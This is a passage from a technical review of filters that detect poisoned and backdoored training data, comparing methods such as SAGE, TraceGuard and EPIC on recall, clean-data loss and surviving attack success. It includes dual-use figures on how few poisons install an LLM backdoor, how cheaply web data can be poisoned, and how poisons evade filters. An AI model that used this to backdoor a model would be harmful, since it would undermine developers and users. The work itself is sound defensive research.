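- Meta-Sift ranks images in order to pick out a clean subset of a size that the user chooses. Han and colleagues turned it into a filter by deleting the 1,000 images at the other end of the ranking.
- EPIC drops examples that are isolated from the rest by their gradients during training.

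The table shows averages over 20 poisoned datasets, with the middle of the three limits on how much an attacker could change an image. Each cell gives the number of poisons among the deleted images.

| Attack | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 497 of 769 | 85 of 273 | 42 of 1,000 | 454 of 9,190 |
| Bullseye polytope | 496 of 832 | 176 of 363 | 84 of 1,000 | 481 of 9,237 |
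| Gradient matching | 480 of 897 | 39 of 225 | 51 of 1,000 | 60 of 20,174 |

SAGE caught at least 96% of the poisons and deleted between 270 and 420 clean images, less than 1% of the clean data. EPIC's recall was close to SAGE's on the first two attacks, but it deleted about 8,700 clean images each time. Against gradient matching, EPIC deleted 40% of the dataset and caught 12% of the poisons. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 200 poisons, more than three times as many. The attack success rate in that test was 5% with either filter, so it alone would not have shown that EPIC deleted over 19,000 more images than SAGE.

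Meta-Sift was designed to find 1,000 images that are very probably clean, which is a different task from finding 500 poisons, so this result is little evidence of how well it does its intended job. The budget of 1,000 was also fixed in advance and happened to be twice the number of poisons.

SAGE also has an advantage, because it is given two verified poisons. At a base rate of 1%, an inspector who recognised every poison would have to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons whose labels were correct. An inspector with that miss rate would have to check about 1,400 images on average. For 250 poisons in 10 million examples, even a perfect inspector would need to check about 80,000. The method therefore suits a defender who already has evidence of an attack, such as from an incident investigation.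 If the verified set contains no poisons, every gⱼ and every score is 0, and the filter deletes nothing.

The choice of verified clean images also affects how many clean images the filter discards. When Han and colleagues drew the verified images at random instead of taking two from each class, the number of clean images deleted rose from about 180–220 to about 1,500–2,200, and the filter needed about five verified poisons, not two, for comparable recall. A likely reason is that some classes then had no verified clean image, so ordinary images from those classes had no close clean match to lower their scores. The paper doesn't explain why the 180–220 deletions are fewer than the 350–510 in its main results for the same three attacks at the same strength.

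### A cutoff inferred from the data

TraceGuard, a filter for image-text data, needs neither a budget nor verified examples. It uses two public CLIP encoders, one for images and one for text, to compute six features for each pair. These measure, for example, whether an image's nearest neighbours also have similar captions, how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the dataset, and whether the caption would fit better without that phrase. The filter then combines the features into five rankings and sets its cutoff as follows:

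1. It counts in how many of the five rankings each example falls in the top 10%. The count runs from 0 to 5 and averages about 0.5 over the dataset.
2. It picks one ranking as a base, preferring one whose top examples also rank highly in the others.
3. For each of 11 candidate shares p, from 1% to 70%, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count inside the top p of the base ranking minus the average count outside.
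4. Among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the largest value of p × (c − 2). If no share qualifies, it takes the top 1%.
5. It looks for a better set, made up either of the examples that share an unusual phrase with the suspects or of a small group above a sharp drop in one of the features. If it finds one with enough contrast, it deletes that set instead.

Suppose the top 5% of examples appear in four of the top tenths on average. The rest of the dataset then averages about 0.32 appearances, so c is 3.68 and the value in step 4 is 0.084. If the top 10% average 3.2 appearances, the rest average 0.2, so c is 3.0 and the value is 0.10. Of the two shares, the filter would choose 10%.

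This calculation does not involve an attack. The rankings also share features, so they tend to agree on some examples even in clean data.

Over 19 attack configurations, *TraceGuard* reports an average recall of 98.4% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5.4%. VDC, a rival filter that uses existing models to look for inconsistencies between images and text, averaged 46.9% recall at an FPR of 23.0%. TraceGuard's FPR ranged from 0% on three attacks to 16.2% on another. At its average recall and FPR, TraceGuard's precision would be about 1.8% if 0.1% of the data were poisoned. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard deleted 5% of the data and caught every poison, but about 94% of the deleted examples were clean because only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned.

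The researchers also varied the poisoning rate to see whether the inferred cutoff would follow it. With 20% of the BadCLIP++ data poisoned, the filter deleted 20.07% of the examples and caught every poison, which a fixed 5% budget could not have done. At each of the four rates they tested between 0% and 5%, it deleted 10% of the data and caught no poisons. It had caught every poison at about 0.3% in the main test, so the particular mix of examples must matter as well as the rate.

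The filter can also delete too much. When 25% of the data for another attack, TokenSwap, was poisoned, it deleted half the dataset, including a third of the clean examples. When half of the TokenSwap data was poisoned, it deleted half and caught 92.1% of the poisons. An oracle cutoff that deleted exactly as many examples as there were poisons, but used a ranking without the refinement of step 5, caught 50.8%, so knowing how many examples to delete is of limited use if the ranking is poor.

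### Clean datasets

When a dataset contains no poisons, recall is undefined and every deletion is an error. A filter that always deletes 20% of each class loses 20% of a clean dataset, and the earlier tests of GraCeFul showed that a clustering rule can lose nearly half. TraceGuard also always changes the dataset, because step 4 always selects something.

The researchers ran the filter on clean examples from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, and from the training and validation parts of COCO, a set of photographs that crowdworkers described. They then mixed equal numbers of examples from these three sources and from CIRR, an image search dataset.

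| Source | Deleted when filtered alone | Deleted within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO, training part | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.8% |
| Whole mixture | | 20.0% |

The totals of 5%, 10% and 20% are all on the filter's list of candidate shares, so in each case it probably deleted the initial set from step 4 without finding a better one. If so, the cutoff moves in large steps, and a small change in the data could double the loss of clean data.

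CC3M lost eight times as much within the mixture as on its own. TraceGuard ranks examples against the rest of the dataset, so an example that is ordinary among other web captions may look strange among carefully written ones. That would explain why the deletions were concentrated in CC3M, although the researchers didn't test it directly. Filtering also reduced CC3M's share of the mixture from 25% to about 18%.

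Agreement among the features did not protect against false positives. In CC3M alone, the filter deleted 43.5% of the examples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of the six features, but only 2.8% of those that ranked there on none. In the COCO validation part, it deleted 2.8% of the first group and 5.5% of the second.

The encoder used to compute the features can change the FPR as much as the data does. On data poisoned by the Shadowcast attack, the filter reached 100% recall with each of two other pairs of public encoders, but it deleted 7.4% of the clean examples with one pair and 49.9% with the other.

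A filter's FPR therefore depends on the clean data it scans. This is also true for text, where GradSentry flagged far more of one clean question-answering dataset than of another. Averaging over sources hides such differences, and mixing the sources can create new ones. CC3M and the two COCO parts lost an average of 6.7% when filtered separately, but the same three lost 18.1% when filtered within the mixture. A defender whose fine-tuning data comes from many collections would also have to choose whether to filter them separately or together, and a single FPR for the whole mixture could hide the loss of a large part of one collection.

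## What does losing clean data do to the trained model?

The usual argument for tolerating false positives is that deleting 1% of a large dataset hardly changes the model, while a missed poison can ruin it, so the defender should set a low threshold and accept the loss of clean data. Smutny (2025) makes this argument explicitly in a paper on finding poisoned images of handwritten digits. The filter is the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the part that learns to tell real images from generated ones. In Smutny's view, flagging a clean image does little harm because a person merely has more images to review or remove, while passing a poisoned image does serious harm.

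Smutny sets the filter's threshold at the average score of a set of clean images. If scores are spread evenly around that average, the filter flags about half of all clean images, but it caught every poisoned image once the attacker's changes were large enough. Smutny also discusses using the method to remove low-quality images, and warns that overusing it this way could leave too little variety in the data.

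Parts of this argument fail on large datasets. People can review a few thousand digits, but the 100,000 examples flagged in the earlier case of 10 million would take one reviewer 42 weeks, so most defenders would delete them without review. A single missed poison also rarely ruins a model, since the attacks described earlier needed from 15 to more than 1,000 poisons.

The claim about quantity is stronger, provided that the deleted examples are a random sample. A common approximation is that a model's error on a task falls with the number n of relevant training examples:

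error = C × n^(−a)

If a is 0.5, for illustration, losing 1% of the examples at random raises the error by 0.5%, and losing 10% raises it by 5.4%. In the test by Chen and colleagues, ONION deleted three quarters of the clean translation examples, but the model's ROUGE-1 score fell by only about a tenth.

### Random and selective losses

False positives aren't a random sample, because a filter deletes the examples that score highest for suspicion. If the score measures how unusual an example is, the filter first deletes examples with rare languages, topics or formats.

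Suppose questions in Welsh make up 1% of a dataset, and half of the examples that a filter wrongly flags are in Welsh. With an FPR of 1%, the filter deletes half of the Welsh questions and about 0.5% of everything else. If the formula applies to each language separately and the errors start out equal, the error on Welsh questions rises by 41%. On a benchmark where 1% of the questions are in Welsh, the average error rises by 0.66%, compared with 0.50% after a random deletion of the same size. Few benchmarks are precise enough to detect that difference. Real models transfer some skill between languages, so the error on Welsh would probably rise by less than 41%.

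Selection can also help the model, because some false positives, such as the noisy images and placeholders described earlier, are probably no loss. The FPR counts a worthless example and a rare, useful one equally.

### What filters for harmful text cost

Most measurements on language models come from filters that remove harmful subjects from pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone build a weapon. Their stronger filter deleted the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. They "erred on the side of over-filtering" to avoid missing harmful text.

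The term list caught 98% of the target documents in one test, with a precision of 58%. Those figures and the make-up of the test set imply that it wrongly flagged about 54% of the clean documents. The clean documents were mostly ordinary biology papers and rewritten versions of them, so an ordinary biology paper was over six times as likely to be deleted as the average pretraining document.

The effect on general ability looks small. The average score over four standard tests was 56.05% for the unfiltered model and 55.53% for the filtered one. Scores changed by less than a point on the three tests that measure common sense or reading comprehension. On the fourth, MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects, the score fell from 44.92% to 43.21%. The MMLU score is itself an average, so a ten-point fall confined to four subjects would lower it by only about 0.7 points if all subjects counted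 equally. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored school and college biology separately from the subjects unrelated to biology, and they saw no apparent net loss outside biology.

They also tried a more careful filter in the last phase of training, using a classifier to review the documents that the term list flagged. Documents the classifier cleared replaced those it rejected. The model scored 44.82% on MMLU, almost the same as without filtering, and its four-test average rose to 57.88%. Nearly all of the rise came from one reading test, so chance may explain much of it.

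The experiment can't show the effect of the deletions alone. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they repeated some documents to make up for the deleted ones. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't train a model on data with the same amount removed at random.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. Their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering individual tokens slightly lowered performance on biology, but not on other sciences or the humanities. For smaller models, they varied the filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filtering lowered performance across the board, although larger models recovered more from the remaining text. These results give some support to the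 view that false positives do little harm, but only with large models and plenty of data.

A later experiment by Rathi and Radford showed damage that the multiple-choice tests had missed. They fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained after document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions, while models trained after token filtering learned the distinction at least as well as the unfiltered model. Deleting only the suspicious tokens does less damage than deleting the whole document, but a poison filter could do this only if it could identify the words that carry the attack.

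Some filters remove text about certain groups of people at higher rates than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. A list of obscene words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of this difference reflects the list's purpose, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Women's share of all mentions also changed little, falling from 21.5% to 21.2%.

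Two of Stranisci and Hardmeier's filters score how closely a document resembles a reference collection, so they are more like a poison filter that looks for outliers. One used pages linked from Reddit as its reference and removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, so text unlike the reference pages was, if anything, less likely to be harmful. The researchers didn't train models on the filtered text, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

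*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a way to keep recall high without losing the content of flagged texts. The researchers score each text with two methods and keep the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. They then rewrite harmful texts to explain the harm while keeping historical and scientific facts. Rewriting is riskier for poisoned data because it can leave the malicious response in place, as back-translation did.

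The pattern of losses in these studies probably applies to poison filters better than the size of the losses does. A filter for weapons biology wrongly removes ordinary biology, so an evaluator knows which abilities to test. A poison filter can wrongly remove clean data on any subject, as TraceGuard's uneven deletions from clean sources showed, so an evaluator would have to read a sample of the deleted examples to learn what to test.

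### The same number deleted at random

To separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which examples the filter removes, an evaluator can train one model on the unfiltered dataset, one on the filtered dataset, and one on the dataset with as many examples deleted at random as the filter removed. The gap between the unfiltered and random-deletion models shows the effect of having less data. The gap between the random-deletion and filtered models shows the effect of the filter's choices.

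But the filter also deletes poisons, while random deletion leaves most of them in place. Training another model after deleting every poison and nothing else shows how much of the change comes from losing them.

*TraceGuard* reports results for all of these models under seven attacks on image-text data. The table shows their performance on clean inputs. The first three rows are averages over three training runs, and the others come from a single run. In the single-run rows, the random deletions removed only clean examples.

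| Attack | Unfiltered | Random deletion | TraceGuard | Only the poisons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 39.5% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| BadCLIP | 58.0% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 98.1% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 83.0% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| Shadowcast | 90.2% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 69.5% |
| MP-Nav | 88.3% | 82.3% | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| TokenSwap | 55.0% | 28.2% | 93.9% | 98.9% |

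The BadCLIP row supports the view that false positives do little harm to the trained model. The filter deleted 3.6% of the clean examples, and the four models differ by at most 0.3 points.

On MP-Nav and Shadowcast, filtering lowered clean performance by 14 and 18 points, but deleting only the poisons lowered it even further. The MP-Nav poisons made up about 0.6% of the dataset, judging by the published removal rates, and deleting them lowered clean performance by 18 points. The researchers conclude that false positives can't be the whole explanation, because removing poisons also changes ordinary learning. They don't explain how. These poisons are plausible pairs of images and text, so they may also have taught the model something that helps on the clean test.

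The right baseline for measuring the harm from false positives is therefore a model trained on all the clean data and none of the poisons. Compared with that model, false positives do no harm on either attack.

The same problem affects comparisons between defences. RobustIT changes the training procedure instead of filtering the data. On MP-Nav, it cut the attack's success by 94 points, about as much as TraceGuard did, but its clean performance fell by 37 points, compared with 14 for TraceGuard. Removing the poisons' influence may itself cause part of each fall, so the difference between the two is more informative than either figure. On Shadowcast, TraceGuard lost more clean performance than RobustIT, 19 points compared with 14, but it also suppressed more of the attack.

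ToxicTextCLIP is the only attack in the table where losing the clean examples flagged by the filter seems to have harmed the model. When the researchers deleted only the poisons that TraceGuard had caught, clean performance was 85.0%. When they also deleted the filter's false positives, 4.1% of the clean data, it was 81.6%. Deleting clean examples at random did not lower performance. The 3.4-point gap would be expected if the filter had picked out useful examples, but it comes from one run. On BadCLIP++, the random-deletion model's performance had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, so the gap could easily be chance.

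The TokenSwap row is a poor guide to the effect of losing a small amount of clean data. Its published recall and FPR suggest that half of the dataset was poisoned and that the filter deleted half of the examples. A control that removed the same number of examples from only the clean half may have left almost no clean data, which would explain the fall from 55.0% to 28.2%. Clean performance also rose by 39 points after filtering in this test but fell by 10 points in the paper's main comparison.

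After filtering, clean performance rose on nine of the 19 attacks in the main comparison and fell on the other ten, and the false positive rate poorly predicted the direction of the change. TraceGuard wrongly deleted 16.2% of the clean examples in the BadMLLM test, its highest rate, yet the clean score rose by 1.7 points. That score counts the ordinary prompts that get a non-empty answer without the attacker's content, so a model could lose a lot of knowledge before the score changed.

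A stricter control would isolate the effect of which clean examples the filter flags. The evaluator makes two copies of the dataset and removes the poisons that the filter caught from both. The evaluator then deletes the flagged clean examples from one copy and an equal number of random clean examples from the other. Any difference between the two trained models, beyond chance, comes from which clean examples were deleted. It's best to measure this difference on the kinds of examples the filter deleted most often, as well as on a general benchmark.

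### Small datasets

The same FPR can do more harm in a small dataset. The next table assumes an FPR of 1%. It also assumes that a rare kind of example, such as requests for recipes in verse, makes up 0.1% of the data and that the filter flags half of these examples. The web-scale row uses the estimated 155 million documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set.

| Dataset | Examples | Clean examples deleted | Rare kind before filtering | Rare kind after filtering |
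|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 15,000 | 150 | 15 | 7 or 8 |
| HH-RLHF (preferences) | 161,000 | 1,610 | 161 | about 80 |
| Web text for pretraining | 155 million | 1.55 million | 155,000 | 77,500 |

The filter deletes the same share in every row, but the web corpus still has five times as many rare examples as Dolly has examples in total. The effect on the model depends on how many examples it needs to learn something. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, models picked up a planted behaviour from a few dozen examples, almost regardless of the dataset's size. Nobody has shown that harmless rare behaviours follow the same rule, but if they do, cutting 161 examples to 80 could bring a behaviour close to the point where the model stops learning it, while cutting 155,000 to 77,500 would make little difference.

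Fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that the model gained in pretraining, as Rathi and Radford point out. This also reduces the harm of losing clean data. A model trained on thousands of poems may not need 15 example recipes in verse to write one. The harm is likely to be greater for behaviour that pretraining text rarely shows, such as following a company's rules on when to refuse a request.

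Lost examples are also harder to replace in small datasets. Web text is plentiful and repetitive, so a developer can fill a gap with more of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But someone would have to write each replacement for a lost Dolly instruction by hand.

In preference data, a filter that flags labels at odds with those of similar examples, as neighbour disagreement does for images, can't distinguish an attacker's reversed label from an honest minority opinion. Suppose that 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, or 4,830, concern questions on which crowdworkers split 70 to 30. If the filter deletes half of the 1,449 minority choices, it removes only 0.45% of the dataset but shifts the split on those questions to 82 to 18. A larger dataset wouldn't reduce this distortion if the filter deleted the same share of minority choices.

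## How much of the attack survives the poisons that a filter misses?

A filter that misses some poisons can still stop an attack, because the ones it leaves may be too few to change the model. If an attacker plants m poisons and the filter has recall r, the number that reaches training is

poisons left = m(1 − r)

If a filter has recall r, an attack that needs k poisons works only if the attacker plants at least k / (1 − r) of them. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisons were enough, so an attacker facing a filter with 95% recall would need to plant 5,000.

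A filter with 50% recall doubles the number of poisons an attacker must insert, one with 90% recall raises it tenfold, and one with 99% recall raises it a hundredfold. Raising recall from 90% to 95% doubles the number, as does raising it from zero to 50%.

### When a modest filter is enough

Suppose the attacker can plant at most C poisons. The filter changes the outcome only if C is at least k but less than k / (1 − r). If C is below k, the attack fails even without a filter, and if C is k / (1 − r) or more, it succeeds despite the filter. A filter therefore needs recall above 1 − k/C to stop an attacker who can plant more than k poisons. The table applies this to three of the attackers described earlier, with k = 250.

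| Attacker | Poisons the attacker can plant | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 workers who produced equal parts of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF | 1,600 | 84% |
| Owner of a collection of 10,000 examples inside a larger mixture | 10,000 | 97.5% |
| Someone who can alter 0.27% of a corpus of 155 million web documents | about 420,000 | 99.94% |

A filter with 90% recall would stop the dishonest worker but neither of the others. If the attack needed only 50 poisons, the required recall would rise to 97%, so this filter would not stop the worker either.

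Cost doesn't limit the web attacker either. Poisoning 40,000 images in LAION-400M would cost an estimated $60, and at that rate 250 poisons cost about 38 cents and 5,000 cost $7.50.

The formula assumes that recall stays the same when the attacker plants more poisons. But a clustering filter, or a person looking through the data, may find 5,000 similar examples more easily than 250. The attacker would then need to plant more than k / (1 − r) poisons.

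A filter's recall can be far lower against an attacker who can run the filter, because the attacker will plant the poisons that pass it. When Dey and Islam let an attacker do this, recall fell to 1.4%, which raises the number of poisons the attacker must plant by only 1.4%.

Changing poisons to evade a filter can weaken the attack, though. In one test in *TraceGuard*, the attacker changed both the images and the wording of the BadCLIP++ poisons, and the filter's recall fell to 1%. But even without a filter, the altered poisons worked only 8.1% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the originals. The Text-Guided Backdoor attack lost less of its strength. With two alternative wordings, recall fell to 12.7% and attack success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

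### Attacks that depend on the share of poisons

For an attack that needs a certain share of the data, deleting clean examples works against the defender. With f for the false positive rate,

poisons per clean example after filtering = poisons per clean example before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

At a recall of 95%, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% hardly matters, since the ratio of poisoned to clean examples falls by a factor of 19.8 instead of the 20 it would fall by with no false positives. At an FPR of 50%, the ratio falls by a factor of only 10.

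At the 5% threshold reported for preference data, an attacker facing no filter needs 8,050 of the 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, or five of the 100 workers. A filter with 50% recall and a 1% FPR raises the requirement to 9.4% of the comparisons, or about ten workers. With 95% recall and the same FPR, the attacker would need 51% of the dataset. The weaker filter would not stop an attack that needs 250 poisons in total, because one worker could still plant the required 500. Modest filters are therefore more useful against attacks that depend on the share of poisoned data, where the attacker already has to plant thousands of examples.

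A filter raises the share of poisons in the training data when its recall is lower than its false positive rate. In the gradient-matching test of Han and colleagues, EPIC removed 60 of 500 poisons and about 20,000 clean images. The number of poisons fell by 12%, but their share of the data rose from 1% to 1.5%, which would help an attack that depends on the share.

Surviving poisons also have more effect if the model sees them several times. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments made only one pass through the data, so they don't show whether 25 poisons seen four times each have the same effect as 100 seen once. A developer who makes up for deleted documents by repeating the rest, as O'Brien and colleagues did, also repeats any surviving poisons.

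### The steep and flat parts of the curve

So far, k has been a sharp threshold, but attack success rises over a range of poison counts. Souly and colleagues measured this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. They ran five fine-tuning experiments at each setting and fitted

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisons. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, this gives a success rate below 9% for up to nine poisons. Between nine and 30 it climbs to 78%, and beyond that it flattens out at 86%.

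The next table shows what the formula implies for a filter, if the surviving poisons are as effective as the average one.

| Recall | 50 poisons planted | 200 planted | 1,000 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 80% | 11% | 84% | 86% |
| 90% | 1% | 55% | 86% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 11% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 11% |

If the attacker planted 200 poisons, raising the filter's recall from 90% to 95% cuts attack success from 55% to 11%. The same increase makes almost no difference if the attacker planted 50, because the attack already fails at 90% recall, or 1,000, because the 50 poisons the filter still misses are enough to install the backdoor.

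The table shows the shape of the curve more reliably than its exact position. The similar formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, given earlier, reaches 80% success at about 35 poisons in 10,000 examples, but the attack took 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding may explain the difference, because with a base of 0.94 instead of the published 0.9, the formula would reach 80% at about 59 poisons.

The flat parts probably have simple causes. A few poisons make the planted answer more likely, but it remains much less likely than the normal one, so the model almost never gives it. Once the model nearly always gives the planted answer after the trigger, adding more poisons has little effect. In between, the two answers are about equally likely, so a small change in the model can change which one it gives.

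The same pattern holds in pretraining, where 100 poisoned documents failed to install a backdoor but 250 and 500 both succeeded. A filter with 60% recall would therefore stop an attacker who planted 250 documents, because only 100 would remain. If the attacker planted 500 and the filter had 50% recall, 250 would remain and the backdoor would still work.

The number of surviving poisons at which attack success rises steeply depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5-turbo tests described earlier, 50 survivors would be well above the number needed for 80% success at the highest learning rate and well below it at the lowest. The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisons at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 were too few to install the backdoor, which took 100 or more.

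Results also vary most between runs on the steep part of the curve, where recall matters most. Souly and colleagues added runs at 30 to 60 poisons because success varied more there. The *SilentCall* runs that differed only in random seed also gave very different results near the boundary between failure and success.

The success of some attacks may rise more gradually with the number of poisons. In the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, 200 times as many poisoned documents raised the success of the malicious command from 1.4% to only 20%. Two measurements can't show the shape of the curve between them, but if the rise is steady, each gain in a filter's recall would weaken the attack a little rather than stop it outright.

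### High recall with little effect on the attack

TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poisons in each of its 19 tests. Attack success after training on the filtered data was at most 1% in 13 of the tests and at most 10% in 17. But against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons only the captions, attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

*TraceGuard* compares three filters on this attack. CLIPScore deletes pairs whose image and caption match poorly. The last column compares the model trained with each filter to a model trained without one in a matched run.

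| Filter | Recall | Clean data deleted | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 93.7% | 4.1% | −46.1 points |
| VDC | 93.8% | 31.1% | +0.1 points |
| TraceGuard | 91.3% | 4.1% | +0.9 points |

CLIPScore and VDC had almost the same recall, but only CLIPScore weakened the attack. The two filters may have missed different poisons. VDC also deleted almost a third of the clean data, which raised the poisoned share of the remaining data.

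A separate set of runs, with one model for each kind of deletion, gives some idea of why TraceGuard failed:

| Examples deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Only the poisons TraceGuard caught | 79.0% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
| Random clean examples, as many as TraceGuard deleted | 94.4% |
| All poisons | 1.6% |

The published recall figures are consistent with a set of 900 poisons, of which TraceGuard missed 78. With those 78 left in the data, the attack was almost as strong as before filtering. That number may be enough to reach the flat upper part of the curve of attack success against number of poisons, or the filter may have missed the most effective poisons. A run with 78 randomly chosen poisons left in the data would help to distinguish the two explanations.

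Losing clean data may also have helped the attacker, since both runs that deleted clean examples but left some poisons ended above 90%. But the unfiltered model reached 93.1% in the main comparison and 81.2% here, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Against BadCLIP++, most of the reduction in attack success came from removing the last few poisons. VDC caught 89.7% of the poisons and lowered attack success by 24 points, while TraceGuard caught all of them and lowered it by 88.

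TokenSwap was the other attack that stayed above 10% in the main comparison, where it succeeded 39.2% of the time after filtering. In the separate runs it succeeded 6.3% of the time. TraceGuard caught 92.1% of TokenSwap's poisoned examples, but if half the dataset was poisoned, as the published figures suggest, about 8% of the data left after filtering was still poisoned. The success rate of a third attack, CBV, rose from 4.4% to 6.8% after filtering, but the attack had hardly worked without a filter.

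The success rate of an attack can vary a great deal between runs even without a defense. On a simple patch backdoor, TraceGuard caught every poison and lowered attack success by 37.5 points, while VDC caught 98.4% and lowered it by 87.5. Attack success after TraceGuard was at most 10%, so it was at most 47.5% before filtering, compared with at least 87.5% before VDC was applied. The changes for all the filters were multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests a test set of only eight inputs.

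In Dey and Islam's label-changing experiments, filters that caught 45.0% and 28.4% of the poisons left attack success rates only about two percentage points apart.

### Retraining and its cost

Recall does not measure where the surviving poisons lie on the curve, whether they are stronger than the average poison, or how the loss of clean data affects the attack. To measure the combined effect, the evaluator has to train a model on the filtered data and test it with the trigger. The training has to start from a model that has not seen the poisons. An existing backdoor fades slowly under clean training, as Souly and colleagues found in pretraining, so if the evaluator fine-tuned the poisoned model on the filtered data, the test would measure the old backdoor as well as the effect of the surviving poisons.

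Estimates of each example's influence take less compute, but they can mislead. For Text-Guided Backdoor, *TraceGuard* compared the filter's six features with a gradient-based estimate of how much each example strengthened the attack. The correlations were between −0.05 and 0.26. Judging by these, one would probably have expected the filter to fail, but the attack succeeded only 1.6% of the time after filtering, close to the 1.3% after every poison was deleted.

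The test also has to come after any later training. Further training on German questions with English answers almost removed the backdoor from Pythia. It also weakened the one that Souly and colleagues had planted in GPT-3.5-turbo, where 100 or more such examples cut attack success below 30%. A filter that seems to leave too many poisons may therefore be good enough if the developer's later training happens to counteract the planted behaviour, but few developers could count on that.

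Comparing three filters on four attacks with three random seeds takes 84 training runs: 36 on filtered data, 12 on unfiltered data, and 36 after deleting as many random examples as the filter removed. Dey and Islam needed 56 minutes to train their small image network. At that speed, the 84 runs would take a little over three days on one machine.

Filters that score examples with a model trained on the poisoned data require an extra training run before each run on the filtered data. Dey and Islam report that scoring with SPECTRE and then retraining took the equivalent of 2.00 training runs, while the same pipeline with a ready-made image network took 1.08.

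The computation needed to pretrain a language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run with 13 billion parameters took about 470 times as much computation as one with 600 million. For the language-switching attack, they avoided full runs by resuming training of a half-trained Pythia model for a few hundred steps, compared with 143,000 in its full training.

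### What smaller stand-ins can show

An evaluator without the compute for full-size runs can train a smaller model on less data. If the attack depends on the number of poisons, the smaller run should include as many as the filter missed in the full dataset. For example, if a filter with 95% recall leaves 12 of 250 poisons among 10 million examples, the evaluator can mix those 12 with 100,000 clean examples and fine-tune a model on the mixture. The filter still has to run on the full dataset, because its recall can change with the base rate.

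This shortcut doesn't work for an attack that depends on the poisoned share of the data, because the same share of 100,000 examples would be about a tenth of one poisoned example. It could also miss an attack that grows stronger with more clean data, such as the one Clarke and colleagues found.

The evaluator can also measure the curve once, by fine-tuning the small model on different numbers of poisons, and use it to estimate the effect of any filter from the number of poisons it misses. Souly and colleagues measured such a curve for GPT-3.5-turbo, using 0 to 180 poisons in steps of ten. The estimate would be wrong for a filter that misses unusually strong poisons, as may have happened with ToxicTextCLIP, so it needs at least one check using the poisons the filter actually missed.

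The size of the model can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, fine-tuned four chat models with the same training settings for each attack. One attack, VPI, uses a topic as its trigger and makes the model write about it with the sentiment the attacker wants. It succeeded 13.8% of the time on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and 81.7% on the version with 13 billion. Size isn't the only cause, because VPI also succeeded 72.7% of the time on Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters.

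Almost any filter would look good against VPI on the smaller Llama, because the attack barely worked even without a filter. Other attacks work better across models. When Li and colleagues used a single inserted word to make the models refuse requests, the attack succeeded between 91.5% and 94.5% of the time on all four.

A test on a small stand-in model is therefore more convincing when the attack survives the filter than when it fails. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the same number of poisons worked at every model size, and in the adapter experiments described earlier, the larger of the two models needed fewer. If 12 poisons that the filter missed install a backdoor in a small model, a developer should expect them to do so in a large one. This isn't certain, because GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisons than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the harmful-request test. OpenAI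 doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Souly and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the model's size, the learning rate or the training method.

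## What should an evaluation of a filter report?

Most published evaluations report the attack success rate but leave out many other measures. Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs, and about 5% gave the defence's running time. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model when there is no attack. About 58% tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

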